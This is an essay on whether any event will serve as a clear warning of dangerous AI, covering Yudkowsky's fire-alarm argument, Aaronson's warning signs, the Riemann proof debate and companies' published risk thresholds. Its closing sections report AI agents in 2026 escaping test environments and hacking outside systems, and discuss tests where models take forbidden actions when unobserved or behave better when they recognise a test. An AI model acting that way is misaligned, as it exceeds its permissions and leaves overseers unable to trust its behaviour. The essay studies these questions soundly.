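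Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AI. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected that there would be warning signs of AGI, but that people would always be able to argue about them.

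One of his reasons was that inventions can look far away even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Someone who can't see how to do something feels much the same about it whether it is two years away or fifty.

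He also described a selection effect. People are unsure how hard tasks are, so the first impressive ones that AI manages tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When AI manages such a task, observers learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than they thought. He believed that people had learned mostly about chess from Deep Blue, and more about AI from AlphaGo. This effect is a better reason for reclassification than wounded pride, but anyone can cite it after any result.

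Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months a system reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that most confident talk about distant AGI was not based on any model of progress.

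A reader of *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, a reply to the essay, compared this to expecting climate scientists to predict the weather. The comparison is partly fair, since a long-term view need not imply anything about next year. But climate scientists can say which observations over a decade or two would count against their views, and the panel could have tried to do the same.

### Did events move people?

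In 2013 Yudkowsky made a related prediction about people who say that everyone will see the truth once some event happens. He expected a little media excitement, and then the same people would say the same things as before. A few more scientists, mostly young ones, might change their minds. The public would not be able to tell news of the event from any other press release, and politicians would use it to argue for policies they already favoured.

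It is too pessimistic to assume that scientists won't admit to changing their minds. Hinton was 75 and Hofstadter 78 when they said in 2023 that they had changed theirs. Between two surveys, AI researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that after the Riemann proof, leading figures in Silicon Valley warned of a loss of human control and called for limits on AI. Some had said similar things before, but embarrassment clearly didn't stop them from speaking publicly.

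The central claim of the 2017 argument has held up better, because no result has yet produced general agreement. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, people would still be protesting that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and critics have moved on to other objections. He also expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until just before AGI arrived. Unless AGI is very near, that looks wrong, given how many people have since changed their forecasts.

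Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. She suggests that when people do leave a building, it is often because someone in authority tells them to or because the noise is unbearable.

She thinks groups usually come to act on a danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and concern grows or fades with what they find. For example, smaller groups were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating it before the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then banned those chemicals. Concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms also began with a few scientists,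 and others opposed those scientists up to the conference that considered the risks. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the closest thing in history to an unmistakable alarm, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

Grace's account fits the years since ChatGPT better than the idea of total paralysis does. Hinton, Bengio and Aaronson each spoke up despite some loss of dignity, and made it easier for the next person to do so. But gradual escalation takes time, and whether there is enough of it depends on how fast the danger grows, which people disagree about. Grace herself says the process does not look obviously up to the challenge.

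Her most useful observation is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should then do. An individual can do something similar by saying, "I'm not worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off I'll go outside." Embarrassment has less influence on a cautious rule written long before any emergency, because the person writing it doesn't look frightened.

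### Aaronson's list

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, argues that sceptics had a rule for when to panic and are now refusing to follow it. Twenty years earlier, he writes, many computer scientists said that a superintelligence would not take over the world without warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium problems.

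Writing in September 2026, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, he describes his view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for what had happened since. He has no patience with people who respond to each event by naming another that would really convince them. His test is to imagine sending the news back twenty years. If his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity, roughly the point at which AI progress outruns human control, he thinks he has to agree now, without changing his standard.

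One weakness of the argument is that Aaronson wrote the list in 2026. Anyone reconstructing old expectations is likely to remember the signs that have since appeared and forget the others. One of Yudkowsky's panellists named a robot that could put away the dishes, and Aaronson says he still unloads his own dishwasher. But several researchers did put similar expectations in writing, and his account of what sceptics used to say is quite believable.

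The list also mixes signs of ability, such as solving a Millennium problem, with signs of danger, such as breaking out of containment. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Even if sceptics did name these signs, Bayes' rule does not say that they should panic when the signs appear. Suppose a sceptic gave a 5% chance that AI would escape human control within some period, and was certain that AI would solve a Millennium problem first if so. The size of the update then depends on how likely the same feat was in a world where people stay in control. If that probability was 50%, the sceptic's estimate rises from 5% to

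0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

If it was 5%, the estimate rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

A sceptic in 2006 would probably have chosen the lower probability, since few people then could imagine a machine that did great mathematics but was otherwise fairly harmless. Many now say such a machine was always quite likely. They may have learned this from watching real systems, or they may have adjusted the probability to avoid the conclusion. Aaronson's test of imagining the news sent back in time guards against the second possibility, but it also excludes anything people have learned since.

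### Was Riemann the sign most often named?

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, written after the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky says the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He says the methods behind the proof should extend to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level can't be made into a bomb, but the same process may soon produce material that can.

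He also argues that this result avoids the selection effect, because people chose the Riemann hypothesis as a test before any AI could attempt it. Earlier successes may have involved famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. This is a good argument, and it answers the point he made in 2017.

The claim that people named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign more often than anything else has thinner support. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reports that Yudkowsky had earlier named it as a dangerous threshold. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". The hypothesis also appears in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where, as Williams recounts, an AI told to prove it turns the solar system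 into a giant computer. But Bostrom's story is about an AI pursuing a harmless goal by terrible means, not about a proof being a warning sign.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who fears that AI will soon escape human control, had planned to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander as another case of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance. When he looked it up, he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP. He openly acknowledged the mistake, which shows how easily someone can misremember a prediction so that it fits the news. At least two people did name Riemann in advance, but nobody seems to have counted how often others did, or how often they named something else.

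Few people saw the proof coming. According to Häggström, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. By mid-August 2026 Claude had made an advance on a related question about prime numbers, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of one paper and a useful correction for anyone who had misread it, but the hypothesis was proved about three months later. As with Wright and Fermi, expectations shortly before the result were a poor guide to how close it was.

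New tests appeared almost immediately. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him within a week that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. This might be a reasonable test of creativity, though very few mathematicians have passed it either, and the researcher would need to say what he will conclude if an AI does.

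### When a sign is a poor proxy

People choose a sign because it is easier to observe than the thing they care about, and they can choose badly. Hofstadter expected a chess champion to have general intelligence, but Deep Blue had none. The Riemann proof may be a similar case if, as Williams suggests, the ability to produce it does not carry over to much besides mathematics and coding.

Another reply, which Häggström quotes and calls "cope", is that a problem solved sooner than expected was perhaps easier than expected. Nate Soares, who has long worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, granted this but answered that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, people should worry that finding far more efficient AI algorithms will be "easier than expected" too. If people overestimate the difficulty of hard intellectual problems in general, they probably overestimate the difficulty of the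 dangerous ones too, so the reply offers little reassurance. Soares's answer is weaker if the proof was easier for a reason specific to mathematics, such as how quickly a program can check each attempt.

Snider accepts that the proof shows great ability and that AI will soon speed up AI research, but denies that the proof shows more danger. He argues that AI has become superhuman at research before it acts widely in the world on its own, which he considers lucky. Claude worked on the problem for long periods without supervision, and there were no reports of it breaking into a university's computers to find someone else's solution. A model this able and reliable might help make AI safe.

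People can agree completely about a feat and still disagree about whether it is good news, as they did in this argument. An absence of bad news is weak evidence of trustworthiness, particularly in a year when other agents had broken into systems. A commenter added that the optimists were assuming that a solution exists. The proof is excellent news if making a superintelligent AI safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis. If it is much harder or impossible, AI companies have gained a powerful tool for building such systems but little help in controlling them.

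Whether someone can fairly call a sign a poor proxy depends partly on whether they had accepted it as a sign. People who never accepted Riemann have nothing to take back, but anyone who did, like Sutherland, would have to explain what they have learned that they could not have known in 2024. Such an explanation was easy after Deep Blue, because anyone could see that the machine had a chessboard built into its chips. It is harder with Claude, because the same family of models also writes software and answers questions about almost everything.

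The reply is also more credible if the person giving it names a better warning sign. Somebody who thinks mathematics is special because proofs are easy to check should expect AI to keep struggling with research that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work fit that expectation so far. If AI starts directing long research projects whose results take months to judge, anyone relying on this reply should drop it.

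### Thresholds that companies have written down

Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they will treat their own systems as more dangerous. These thresholds are the closest thing in AI to the alarms that Grace says people build. They are also a form of precommitment, and in several of the earlier cases, researchers who had put their terms in writing also updated well.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which the company meets if it has either observed a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

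Including expectations in the rule makes sense because a rule that waits for the full effect may apply only when little time is left to respond. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about waiting for certainty. But outsiders can check a measurement far more easily than an expectation. A company could declare such a threshold met early out of caution, or delay it by lowering its forecast slightly, and outsiders would have trouble telling which forecasts were honest.

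METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said that it understated the acceleration. On 5 November, METR also published an estimate, based on internal data, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Five days later, Anthropic still based its declaration mainly on what it expected to happen. The two positions are compatible if the threshold requires a broader or larger speed-up than the one METR estimated. At the least, people with access to much of the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has already been met.

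Google DeepMind's statements about AI's contribution to its progress also differ. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

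Both statements could be true. AI might be doing much of the work needed to keep progress from falling below its old trend, or things might have changed within a few weeks. The company might also have presented the same facts to one audience as a risk and to another as an achievement. A numerical threshold with a fixed method of measurement would make such differences easier to resolve.

Companies may also worry that if they declare too early that a threshold has been met, people will ignore the next declaration. Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that early false alarms do not discredit later checks. AI will almost certainly become able to do dangerous things eventually, so it makes sense to keep asking whether it can yet, even though the first few answers will probably be no.

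False alarms can make the next check more worthwhile. Suppose the first dangerous model will be one of the next 20, and each is equally likely to be it. The chance is 5% for the first model, but if warnings about the first ten prove false, it rises to 10% for the eleventh. Alexander recognises that false alarms do sometimes count against the person raising them. He imagines a woman who says before every election that one party will rule as dictators if it wins, and is wrong each time. Her failures count against her because she keeps making the same claim about the same party, whereas the models change from one check to the next.

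### Surprises for the people who worry

Researchers who warn about AI have been surprised too, and the same standards apply to them. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one person wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI most likely between 2032 and 2037. Slow progress until 2028 would therefore contradict few of their forecasts. Another participant hoped people could find ways to make more of these predictions falsifiable sooner. He was right to ask for this, because a forecast of catastrophe that nothing can contradict for ten years has the same fault as a prediction that language models will eventually hit a wall.

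Mistaken alarm can also do harm. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises people who simply adopt Yudkowsky's estimates. After reading the comments, its author conceded that one of the examples might be unfair to him and might need to be removed. The author still maintained that if many people wrongly believe AI will probably kill everyone soon, the belief can do harm, for instance by distorting their choices about careers and funding.

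The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether language models' grasp of human values contradicted earlier warnings. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that grants wishes literally. When someone uses it to get their mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her clear. Yudkowsky argued that people's values are too complicated to put into a short instruction, so anything the instruction leaves out may be lost.

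In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that GPT-4 had made much of this problem look easier. When asked whether blowing up the building is an acceptable way to rescue somebody, GPT-4 answers much as a sensible person would. Barnett thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had seen getting human values into a form a computer could use as a major difficulty. Since a language model can judge outcomes reasonably well when asked, he said, they should admit that this part had gone better than they expected.

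Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misunderstood them. They said they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what people value, and that the difficulty was making it care. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had made this argument years before GPT-4, in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

The reply restates a position that was already on record, but it does not fully answer Barnett. His point was that AI systems had gained a good grasp of human values early, while they were still weak enough to study and developers could use them to help train other systems. Few people on either side had clearly predicted this. He was not accusing the people who replied of having predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Anyone who worried mainly that machines would misread instructions should now worry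 less. Someone who feared that machines would understand perfectly well and act otherwise has learned much less, because a model's answer to a question about values is only indirect evidence of what it will do.

### Is bad behaviour in tests an artefact?

Researchers try to get more direct evidence by giving models a goal, an opportunity to pursue it in a forbidden way, and reason to think nobody will notice. Models sometimes take the opportunity. A common objection is that the setup produced the behaviour. The testers may have closed off every acceptable option, or written a scenario so much like a story about a rogue machine that the model just continued it.

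GPT-3's critics and defenders had a similar argument over prompts. A contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of some behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave badly in real work. They expect a model that would do so to behave badly in the test 90% of the time, but the test is so leading that they expect the same of a model that wouldn't 60% of the time. Seeing bad behaviour in the test then raises their estimate from 10% to only about 14%. If a more realistic test reduced the 60% to 10%, the same behaviour would raise their estimate to 50%.

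The objection that the setup caused the bad behaviour is therefore reasonable and, like a claim that test questions leaked, easy to check. Researchers can give the model an acceptable way out, remove the hints, or make the scenario more like the model's normal work. The critics were right about that test if the bad behaviour disappears, but if it persists through several such changes, people who still blame the setup are explaining the result away.

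Critics who object that a test is unrealistic should apply that objection to good results as well as bad ones. A model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave better than it otherwise would, so anyone who dismisses bad behaviour in a test as unrealistic has no reason to be reassured when a model passes it.

The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 are harder to explain in this way, because they went on to hack systems outside the tests, where their actions were no longer part of an invented scenario. It is a separate question whether they had strange goals of their own, as Aaronson's sceptics had imagined, or were only trying too hard to finish the tasks people had given them.
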